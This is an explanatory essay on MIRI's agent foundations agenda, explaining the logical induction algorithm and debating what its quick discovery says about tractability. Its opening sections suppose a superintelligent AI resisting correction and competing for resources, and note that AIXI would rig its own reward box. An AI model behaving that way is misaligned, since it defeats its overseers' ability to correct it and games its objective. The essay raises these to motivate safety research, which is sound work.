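# Does the quick solution of idealized problems show that agent foundations is tractable?

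## The problems agent foundations set out to solve

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its researchers want a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and pursue goals, which they regard as groundwork for aligning advanced AI. The field took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein drafted its research agenda when they were the institute's only full-time researchers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the agenda as a list of open problems.

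The tractability of such research is how much progress a given amount of further work is likely to bring. It became actively disputed in 2016, the year MIRI researchers published logical induction, an idealized answer to one of the problems on the list.

### Why the founders wanted theory first

The founders worried about machines much smarter than people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so they expected such a machine to compete with people for resources, and to resist correction, unless its designers found a way to prevent this. Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making the agent cooperate while its programmers fix their mistakes. Most of the problems they thought researchers could already work on fell under the first challenge, which MIRI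 calls highly reliable agent design.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing would not be enough, citing a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found this design on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A test covers only what the tester thought to include, and a far more capable search would have far more ways around it.

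So in addition to tests, they wanted to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why this particular system should solve it. The second question has to wait until the system exists, but they argued that work on the first could begin at once. They granted that engineers have often built working things before anyone had the theory. This was part of their concern, since someone might build a superhuman system out of poorly understood parts and then have no way to align it.

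### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

MIRI looked for problems worth studying in advance by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. The usual simplification was to drop all limits on computing power. In a July 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares described the method as imagining a computer the size of Jupiter and asking what program you would write for it. A problem is solved "given unlimited computing power" when someone can write down a procedure that would give the right answer if time and memory were unlimited.

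Soares uses chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a calculating machine's steps follow from one another by necessity and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon published a method by which a machine could. The machine lists every legal continuation of the game as a branching tree, marks each final position as a win, loss or draw, and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best branch. No computer can build the whole tree, but practical chess programs search parts of it and estimate the rest, and it is hard to see how anyone could have designed them without the idea of the tree. Soares hoped that idealized solutions in alignment would supply similar concepts, even though they weren't meant to be run. The example also shows how long a practical solution can take to follow an idealized one. By his count, Deep Blue, the program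 that beat the world champion, came forty-six years after Shannon's paper.

For learning and acting in general, two idealized solutions of this kind already existed.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is a rule for predicting any sequence of observations, such as a stream of 0s and 1s. It assigns each computer program *p* that might be generating the stream a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), where ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more. The probability of seeing a stream that starts with *x* is M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), where the sum runs over all programs whose output starts with *x*. Each new bit of data eliminates the programs that predicted it wrongly, and the weights of the remaining programs determine the probabilities for the next bit. This rule predicts at least as well as any computable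 method, up to a constant amount of error. It is not computable, because some programs run forever without producing another bit and there is no general way to tell which.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the rule from predicting to acting. On each turn the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers all the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions, again giving more weight to shorter ones. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI is uncomputable, like the rule it rests on, and is the usual example of an idealized theory of intelligence.

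Much of MIRI's agenda came from what AIXI leaves out. The formula places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by an input and an output channel, whereas a real machine is a small physical part of the world it reasons about. AIXI also maximizes only its reward signal. If the signal comes from a box that can be opened, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open the box and rig it. The formula also doesn't help with a goal about the world itself, such as producing as much diamond as possible, because its hypotheses are programs that the agent can't look inside to count carbon atoms. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a public Q&A from June 2015, Soares admitted that he could not write a reliable diamond-making program even with unlimited computing power. He called the missing theory "fully naturalized AIXI".

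### Five open problems

Soares broke that missing theory into five large problems in 2015, and he repeated the list in October 2016 during a question session that MIRI (2016) held on the Effective Altruism Forum. In plain words they are:

- **Reasoning under logical uncertainty:** how should a reasoner assign probabilities to claims that logic already settles but that it has not had the time or means to work out?
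- **Choosing the best available decision:** given a model of the world and a set of preferences, how does an agent identify its best action?
- **Induction from inside an environment:** how should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent and runs its computations?
- **Fixing what goals refer to:** how can a goal such as "make diamond" keep its meaning when the agent's picture of physics changes from atoms to protons, neutrons and electrons?
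- **Reasoning about smarter reasoners:** how can an agent have good grounds to trust a successor whose choices it cannot work out in advance?

The problems overlap, and several of them involve logical uncertainty. Decision-making is one example. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same move. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move constant while varying the program's own, so it recommends defection. To do better, the program has to evaluate what would follow if its own code gave an output that, as a matter of logic, it does not give.

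Trusting a successor raises a similar difficulty. A program that could compute everything its successor will do would already be as smart as the successor, so a less capable program has to rely on a general argument. The natural one is "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this argument, because a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Learning about a world from inside it also involves logical uncertainty from the start, because an agent smaller than its world can never compute everything its hypotheses imply. Soares and Fallenstein therefore thought that a theory of logical uncertainty was probably necessary for progress on induction and on decisions too.

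### Why ordinary probability theory fails

Suppose you have the source code of a program that prints the 87,653rd digit of pi. You know exactly what the program does but not what it will print. You could resolve this uncertainty just by thinking, whereas no amount of thinking would tell you how a coin toss you didn't see had landed. Until you have done the calculation, and if you know of no shortcut, 10% seems a sensible probability that the digit is a 7.

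Probability theory does not allow a reasoner to assign 10% to φ, the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. One of the laws of probability is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). If φ is true, then every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so P(φ) must be at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so P(φ) must be 0.

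The result applies to every provable or refutable sentence, not just those about digits. Logicians call an assignment of probabilities coherent when it is a weighted average over complete and consistent theories, each of which gives every sentence a definite truth value. All of these theories contain every theorem, so every provable sentence gets probability 1 and every refutable sentence gets 0. Only sentences that the axioms leave undecided can get intermediate values. A coherent reasoner must therefore know every theorem, a condition called logical omniscience. People do not meet this condition, and no computer program can, because no program can distinguish provable sentences from refutable ones in every case.

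I. J. Good recognized the difficulty in 1950. One remedy, which Ian Hacking explored in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014, is to enforce P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes omniscience but doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the reasoner finds the proof, which is when they matter. A reasoner could be 100% sure that a program will output 0, and also 100% sure that it will output 1, until the reasoner runs the program, and its beliefs would still be perfect in the long run.

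Other attempts failed in other ways. In 2013, Hutter and three co-authors defined a probability distribution over logical sentences that had attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no algorithm can even approximate it. Researchers struggled partly because nobody knew which properties to require or which were possible together. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a technical paper on the subject that January. According to the paper's abstract, no satisfactory theory yet existed.

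### Three questions inside the word "tractable"

Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly for being tractable, by which they meant only that the problems were concrete and allowed immediate progress. They were less sure that anyone could solve them completely. In the later debate over logical induction, people use the word "tractable" in a stronger sense and tend to conflate three questions.

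One question is whether the formal problem has a solution. A reasonable-looking request can turn out to be impossible, as Sawin and Demski's proof shows.

Another question is whether a solution will come soon, that is, before someone builds the systems it is meant to make safe. In 2015 Soares gave a 90% range of roughly 5 to 80 years for the arrival of AI with general, human-like ability. Ten years of work on a single problem could therefore end decades before such AI arrives or several years after.

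A theorem can be correct and found quickly without helping anyone align a real system. Soares acknowledged that his research might prove irrelevant, either because the theory was needed but not ready in time, or because people could build safe AI without understanding, even in theory, why it works. He thought the second possibility too unlikely to "bet the universe on". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, similarly treated "are these the right problems?" and "is progress on them reasonable?" as separate questions that call for separate evidence in MIRI's 2016 session.

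Logical induction appeared in September 2016, less than two years after MIRI published the agenda. It gave rise to the claim that alignment theory can look intractable and then progress quickly once capable people work on it. One rebuttal is that the solution is idealized and does not make progress on the practical problems. The other is that a single success in several years of work is weak evidence about how work on the remaining problems will go.

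## What logical induction solved, step by step

The remedies that Hacking and Christiano had explored left a reasoner free to believe almost anything about a claim until someone found a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues constrained those early beliefs by treating probabilities as prices. Suppose a ticket is worth $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. If you give the claim a probability of 30%, you must buy or sell as many tickets as anyone wants at 30 cents each. If you overlook a pattern in mathematics when you set your probabilities, someone who notices it can make money from you. Logical induction is the requirement that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from you while risking only a limited amount. The paper's main theorem is that a computer program can meet this requirement.

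### Theorems, prices and traders

The reasoner needs a source of settled facts. In the paper, this source is a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences. The list on day *n* is a finite set D_n, and sentences are never removed, so D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 and so on. In the paper's standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Every theorem eventually reaches the list, but one whose shortest proof is very long may take an enormous number of days.

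On each day n, the reasoner writes down a price P_n(φ), between 0 and 1, for every sentence φ. The sequence of these price lists is the market, which resembles a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time. Most people know at once that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of seventeen ones is even.

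A trader is a program that bets against these prices. On day *n* it must compute its strategy within a time limit that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as n² or n⁵. The strategy is a formula that takes the history of prices, including today's, and returns an order, such as buying three shares of φ and selling two of ψ. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, that order costs 60 cents. The strategy need not depend on what the sentences mean. One of the paper's example traders compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

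The formula must also be continuous in the prices, which means that a tiny change in a price can change the order only slightly. A trader can buy less and less as a price rises towards 50 cents and then start selling, but it can't switch at exactly 50 cents from buying a whole share to selling one. Without this rule, the construction would fail on sentences that refer to their own prices.

### When a trader exploits the market

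On any given day, most of the sentences a trader holds shares in are unproved, so the value of its holdings is unclear. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every way that the proofs so far allow. They define a world as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything in D_n true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Plausible worlds may contain deep contradictions that nobody has exposed yet, because a limited reasoner cannot rule those worlds out. The trader's cash and shares together have a definite value in each plausible world W.

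Let T_i be the trade that the trader makes on day *i*, counting both the shares and the money paid for them. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, there is a fixed sum that the trader could never be down by more than, on any day and in any plausible world, and there is no fixed sum that limits how far it could be up. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

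A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day is not a logical inductor, because a trader can make unlimited profit from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the trader buys one share a day and the proof enters the list on day 10. The trader never has more than $4.50 at stake, because from day 10 on every share it holds is worth $1 in all plausible worlds. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day forever.

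The definition also constrains the prices of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" enters the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

### A weaker Dutch book

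The criterion relaxes an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) argued that a person whose degrees of belief break these laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that will lose them money however things turn out, and that a rational person should therefore obey the laws.

The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong when the bets concern logic, because the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that you don't. If you price a bet on "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents and the bookmaker has computed the digit, the bookmaker can take your money without risk. Only logical omniscience would protect you from all such bets. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker standard that a limited reasoner could meet.

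Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the no-Dutch-book condition by restricting the bookmaker to polynomial time and by counting a win only if it grows without limit from a finite stake. A logical inductor can therefore lose money to someone who knows more than it does, as long as the losses eventually stop. The paper also proves that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, so it could price every sentence at zero on day 23 and still qualify.

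### Building a market that no trader can beat

There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, and all their orders can depend on today's prices, so it is surprising that there can be a market none of them can exploit. *Logical Induction* proves that there can by constructing an algorithm, LIA, that works for any deductive process. One routine in LIA sets prices against a single trader, another limits a trader's losses, and a third merges all traders into one.

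**Setting one day's prices.** The first routine, MarketMaker, receives a trader's formula for the day and looks for prices at which the trader has nothing to gain. Start with any list of prices V for the sentences the trader might trade. Adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

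new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + shares of φ ordered at prices V)).

"Logical Induction" admits that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but it works. The possible prices of *k* sentences form a *k*-dimensional cube. The adjustment maps this cube into itself, and the map is continuous because the trader's formula is continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, for each sentence, the trader either orders no shares, wants to buy at $1, or wants to sell at $0. It cannot profit by paying $1 for a share worth at most $1, or by giving away a share that might have value.

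Suppose a trader orders 2 × (0.6 − price) shares of φ. At 40 cents it would buy 0.4 of a share, so the adjustment raises the price to 80 cents. At 80 cents it would sell 0.4 of a share, so the adjustment lowers the price to 40 cents. At 60 cents it orders nothing and the price doesn't change, so 60 cents is the fixed point. If another trader bought a whole share at any price, the only fixed point would be $1.

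A fixed point may involve numbers that no fraction can express exactly, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day *n* in any world. On day 10 that is about a tenth of a cent. The search always ends because fractions close enough to the fixed point will do, and because the trader's order involves finitely many sentences, which leaves finitely many combinations of truth values to check. Over all days the trader's gains add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1, so a market built this way is safe from that one trader.

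**Capping the losses.** The next step merges the traders, but a trader with unlimited losses could cancel out the winnings of a good one. The second routine, Budgeter, prevents this by giving a trader a budget of *b* dollars. If the trader's past trades could already have cost it the whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its further trades. Otherwise, it shrinks today's order just enough to keep every possible loss within the budget. A trader that never comes near the limit trades exactly as before. Any trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so it can still exploit the market under a large enough budget.

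**Merging all traders into one.** The third routine, TradingFirm, goes through every pairing of a computer program with a polynomial time limit, so its list includes every polynomial-time trader. It runs each program for the permitted number of steps and, if the program doesn't output a valid strategy, treats it as placing no order. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so only finitely many traders are active at once. The firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, multiplies the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2^(−k−b), and adds the results. There are infinitely many budgets, but on any one day, budgets above a certain size don't limit a trader's orders, so the sum reduces to a finite calculation.

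These weights limit the firm's total possible loss to $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all *k* and *b*. If some polynomial-time trader could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too, because the firm gets a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit and its other traders can lose at most $2 in total. But LIA uses MarketMaker to set each day's prices against the firm's combined order, which always keeps the firm's winnings below $1. So no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market, and LIA is a logical inductor.

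### A far digit of pi at 5 cents

Let the claim for day *n* be that a certain very distant digit of pi is a 7. The paper picks the digit's position with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no one could compute the digit by day *n* or soon after, although writing the claim down is easy. Suppose that 10% of these claims are true and that they look random to efficient methods. This means that no efficient rule for selecting claims, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out a subset in which the long-run frequency of true claims is different. Suppose also that the market keeps pricing each new claim at 5 cents.

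A share that costs 5 cents pays $1 one time in ten, so it returns 10 cents on average. After 1,000 purchases have settled, a trader has spent $50 and collected about $100. After a million, it has spent $50,000 and collected about $100,000.

Buying a share every day would still fail to exploit the market. The digits take longer and longer to compute, so by the time the first few shares settle, the trader might hold a million unsettled ones. If all of those could still turn out false, the trader could be down by nearly $50,000, and this possible loss would keep growing, so its net worth would have no lower bound. The trader in the proof avoids this by never holding more than one unsettled share in total. It buys again only when a quick test shows that its last purchase has settled. Its profits therefore arrive extremely slowly, but the criterion sets no deadline.

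The continuity rule also prevents the trader from switching abruptly from buying a whole share to buying nothing as the price rises. It might instead buy a full share at 6 cents or less, half a share at 7 cents and nothing at 8 cents or more. A run of false claims can make it lose money for a while. But the assumption of apparent randomness also covers the claims that this trader selects, so about 10% of its purchases pay off in the long run. Its total losses are therefore limited, while its profits can grow without limit.

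No logical inductor can allow this, so the price of the new claim can be below 6 cents on only finitely many days. The same reasoning applies to any other level below 10 cents, and a similar trader that sells shares rules out prices that stay too high. The price must therefore converge to 10 cents.

In the algorithm, prices move because the buyer is part of the merged firm. MarketMaker has to choose prices at which the firm's combined order gains almost nothing, so the buyer's order pushes the claim's price up. Other traders may push it down by selling at 5 cents, but they lose about 5 cents a share on average until their budgets run out. The buyer's winnings increase the amount its budget lets it spend. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the claim about it moves to $0 or $1. The 10% figure depends on the digits being hard to predict, which "Logical Induction" assumes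 but does not prove.

### A sentence about its own price

The market's prices are the output of a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. One can use a method of Gödel's to write a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ on day *n* is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers make money; otherwise, χ is false and sellers make money. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would leave the market with no stable price.

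The continuity rule excludes that trader. A permitted trader might order 10 × (0.5 − price) shares, buying a tenth of a share at 49 cents, selling a tenth at 51 and doing nothing at 50. More generally, any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. In an early draft of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues explained the rule as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices, so that traders cannot respond to arbitrarily small price differences.

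The final paper contains a theorem about such sentences for any threshold *p* strictly between 0 and 1. If χ_n is true exactly when its price on day *n* is below *p*, then P_n(χ_n) converges to *p*. With a threshold of 80 cents, the price ends up so near 80 cents that efficient traders cannot tell whether it will be above or below. To them the sentence looks about 80% likely to be true, which matches its price.

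The paper compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking you how likely you think the claim "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%" is to be true. If you become confident that the claim is true, you make it false, and if you become confident that it is false, you make it true. The stable response is to keep your probability so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%.

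### What follows from the criterion

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm for only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient bettors, and proved that the other ten follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something general, since they didn't have to build in the other ten separately. In their proofs, they assume that a property fails, then describe a trader that would get rich from the failure.

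**Convergence.** For every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) approaches a limit, P_∞(φ), as *n* grows. If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share.

**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices, P_∞, are coherent, so every theorem has a limit of 1 and every refutable sentence has a limit of 0. If the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ). A logical inductor approaches coherence but does not reach it on any day.

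If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, its price has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that the price sank towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. It would collect an unlimited number of shares for its dollar, and no proof would ever exclude the worlds in which they all pay out. This counts as exploitation even though none of the shares ever pays out.

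Logical induction's strength is how early its beliefs improve. Being right in the limit would not be much of an achievement by itself, because a program that prices every sentence at $0 and changes the price to $1 when a proof appears also gets every theorem right eventually.

**Timely learning of patterns.** Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be a sequence of theorems that some program can write down in polynomial time, however hard they are to prove. Then P_n(φ_n), the price of φ_n on day *n*, converges to 1. For every ε > 0, there is a day *N* after which this price is always above 1 − ε. For refutable sentences generated the same way, the price converges to 0.

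Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each particular *n*, the sentence "on input *n* the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. The run may take centuries, although the sentence takes only moments to write. For all large enough *n*, a logical inductor gives the sentence a probability near 1 by day *n*, no matter how much longer the run would take. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before he could check it.

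A logical inductor learns relations between claims in the same way. In this example, it may be unable to predict whether the output on input *n* will be 0, 1 or 2, but its probabilities for the three answers come to add up to 1. Similarly, if exactly three claims in every group of seven are true and it is hard to tell which three, the seven probabilities come to add up to 3.

**Calibration.** A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements it gives an 80% chance turn out to be true. The theorem for logical inductors covers any sequence of decidable sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. Take the sentences whose price lies between *a* and *b*, where the *n*th sentence is priced on day *n* and the cutoffs are slightly smoothed, and suppose there are infinitely many. If the fraction of them that are true converges, its limit lies between *a* and *b*. If the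 fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

The second case can look bad in practice. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each block tied to a different hard-to-compute digit of pi. All the sentences in a block are true if that block's digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But after a true block of a billion sentences, nearly all the sentences it gave 50% will have turned out true, and after a larger false block, nearly all will have turned out false.

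This case is hard because feedback is delayed. A further theorem shows that the average error does go to zero on any selection of sentences where an efficient program can determine whether the earlier ones are true before the reasoner must assign a probability to the next. In slides for a talk on the result, Garrabrant and colleagues took this as a sign that a gambler can avoid exploitation while being calibrated only on bets that settle soon enough.

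**Beliefs about its own beliefs.** Take a sequence of sentences φ_n that a program can write down in polynomial time, and lower and upper bounds a_n and b_n that an efficient formula computes from the market's prices. Choose any margin δ_n that shrinks to zero and that a program can also compute in polynomial time. Then there is an error ε_n, also shrinking to zero, with two properties:

- If P_n(φ_n) is between a_n and b_n by more than δ_n, the inductor gives a probability above 1 − ε_n to the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n".
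- If P_n(φ_n) is outside those bounds by more than δ_n, the inductor gives that sentence a probability below ε_n.

A logical inductor learns to report its own current probabilities correctly, except when a probability is almost exactly on one of the bounds. The probability of χ stays that close to a bound, so the theorem does not produce a contradiction.

A related theorem covers future beliefs. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for φ, assuming it will later give φ a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%. For paradoxical sentences, this conditional probability can still differ from the assumed future one. Let φ be the sentence "the inductor's future probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If that future probability is assumed to be exactly 50%, φ is false, so the inductor's conditional probability for φ is near zero.

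These theorems show how much a reasoner can trust itself despite Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic learns to be nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than *f*(*n*) symbols, for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows. But it never becomes certain that no contradiction has a proof of any length. If the axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor disprove that claim, so the probability the inductor gives it stays strictly between 0 and 1.

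The limiting prices also compare well with Solomonoff induction. If the language gains a series of new symbols about which the axioms imply nothing, these can represent a stream of observed bits. The limiting probability that the stream starts with *x* is at least C × M(*x*), where M(*x*) is Solomonoff's probability and C is a positive constant that does not depend on *x*. For any constant, however large, there are also strings to which the logical inductor's limit gives more than that many times Solomonoff's probability. Like Solomonoff's rule, the limit is not computable, though the prices on each day are.

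### What the paper leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a partial solution. They list seventeen desirable properties, and logical induction has the first twelve. One of the missing properties, which Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, is that a reasoner should become certain of a true general claim as it checks every instance. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can always do this, so no method could have had all seventeen properties. If Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, were true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic, a logical inductor for that theory would never approach certainty about it, however many even numbers it checked.

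The theorems describe infinite sequences of claims and guarantee little about any single one. They don't determine what a logical inductor will believe about the 87,653rd digit of pi on a given day, and two logical inductors can disagree about it for a long time. "Logical Induction" also describes its algorithm as impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor or no bounds on how long that takes.

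The algorithm also does not choose which logical questions to work on. An agent that has to act soon needs to focus on the few that affect its choice, but LIA updates its prices without regard to which questions matter. Like efficiency, this kind of focus is one of the five properties that the paper does not establish.

The last two concern how a reasoner treats old evidence that a new theory explains, and how it judges what would follow if something logically false were true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider both cases interesting but unclear. The second matters for the decision problem on MIRI's list, where a program must evaluate outputs that it does not give. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to claims about those outputs before anyone refutes them, but the paper contains no proof that these probabilities are a sound guide to action.

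## The case that the result shows alignment theory can move fast

In June 2015, ten days after Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director, someone asked him in a public question session what MIRI hoped to achieve in the next five years. Soares named "fully naturalized AIXI", his term for the missing theory of how to build a reliable goal-directed agent with unlimited computing power. He thought five years was wildly optimistic for that, and said he would be thrilled by concrete progress on any one topic in MIRI's agenda.

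Garrabrant and colleagues submitted *Logical Induction* fifteen months later, on 12 September 2016. In MIRI's (2016) question session that October, Soares counted the result as serious progress on two of the five big open problems, maybe three. By his own account, then, a small team had done better than he had hoped, with most of the five years left.

### A test written down beforehand

Soares's most precise forecast dates from February 2016. Wiblin (2016), in *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation*, had proposed asking 10 to 20 well-placed people how good MIRI's work was, because non-experts like himself couldn't tell. Soares replied the next day. MIRI had not yet hit any of its key research targets, he wrote, so an evaluator would have to understand its smaller results and why they might lead to the big ones. Judging MIRI would become much easier once it hit the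 targets or persistently missed them, and he said in advance what he would conclude in each case:

- If MIRI made no concrete progress towards naturalized AIXI over the next four years, he would lose confidence in the approach and eventually change course dramatically.
- If MIRI found important pieces of the theory, he would become more confident, especially if knowledgeable critics had predicted that it wouldn't find them.

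"Concrete progress" meant an algorithm with satisfactory long-run behaviour for any one of the five problems. The list of five comes from this reply. Soares later recalled naming the problems in 2015, but in his answer that June about five-year goals, he discussed only decision theory and logical uncertainty and referred to the agenda for the rest.

Logical induction appeared less than seven months after the February reply. In October, Soares referred back to the test. He said he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if it had produced no result of this calibre within five years, and that in 2015 this had seemed a real possibility.

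Because Soares published the test first, he could not choose a standard to fit the result. Logical induction, an algorithm with long-run guarantees for the first problem on the list, does meet his standard. The test was still loose, since success on any of the five problems would pass it and Soares had defined "satisfactory" only roughly, by linking to earlier papers. He also judged the result himself, during MIRI's annual fundraiser.

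He said the result raised his confidence only a little, since his strategy already assumed that MIRI's methods and mathematical intuitions were sound. Failure would have mattered much more, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose you are 80% confident that a research method works, and you think a working method has an 80% chance of producing such a result in five years, while a bad one has a 20% chance. Success should then raise your confidence to 94%, while failure should lower it to 50%.

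A sceptic who starts at 20% and accepts the same chances should move further, to 50%. If the sceptic had thought a bad method had only a 5% chance of producing the result, they should move to 80%. This is why Soares gave extra weight to results that critics had ruled out. But a sceptic who thinks good mathematicians would probably have found the result with or without MIRI's method has no reason to move.

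### Surprise inside MIRI

Andrew Critch, a coauthor of the logical induction paper, expressed the most explicit surprise at the result. In his slides for a talk on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, he wrote that he had not expected a solution of this kind "for at least a decade". Soares did not name a critic who had ruled out logical induction in his October answers.

Critch concluded that breaking unsettled philosophical questions down into mathematics and working through them was more fruitful than he had thought, and that other alignment problems that seemed "out of reach" might be solved the same way. His examples were decision theory and logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if some false mathematical claim were true. This is the clearest statement of the argument from 2016. In a version of the slides for an autumn seminar on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues,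 he worded the first conclusion more modestly, saying that he would like to see more theorists try this, but he kept the remark about a decade.

Critch also listed three things that had turned out to be more feasible than one might think: resisting exploitation, trusting oneself without paradox, and predicting mathematical facts long before proving them. Each sounds like something that could be proved impossible.

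A theorem does rule out the strictest version of self-trust, in which a system asserts that whatever its future self proves is true. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also co-wrote the paper, explained in the October session that the obstacle goes away once you replace "proves" with "assigns high probability to" and "true" with "probably true". So a problem can look hopeless because its first formal version is impossible, even though a slightly weaker version is possible and still useful.

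The result on self-trust probably also explains Soares's count of "two (maybe three)" problems, though he did not say which ones he meant. Logical uncertainty must be one. The second is most likely reasoning about smarter reasoners, since a future self that has had more time to think is a smarter reasoner. In February he had hoped that this second problem would turn out to be part of the problems of logical uncertainty and decision-making.

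### Low-hanging fruit on strange branches

A handful of people in Berkeley solved a problem that philosophers had discussed since 1950. The same month their paper appeared, Soares (2016) offered an explanation in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, calling the task of extending probability theory to mathematical and logical facts "surprisingly tractable". Open Philanthropy, a funder that would raise its support for MIRI the following year, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's earlier papers.

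One reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had no real feel for computer science and chose unexciting problems. Soares agreed that they thought differently from most of the field, and said this was deliberate. MIRI looked for questions that don't fit established methods, hoping that some deep problems only look hard because the standard tools suit them badly. He thought its best findings had come from picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

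His first example was logical induction itself. In April 2016 MIRI had released two papers that each dealt with half of the problem. The method in *Inductive Coherence* keeps probabilities consistent with logical relations, so if two claims exclude each other, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even while nobody knows whether either is true. The method in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* learns from frequencies, so given enough digits of pi, it assigns the same probability to a distant digit being a 5 as to its being a 3.

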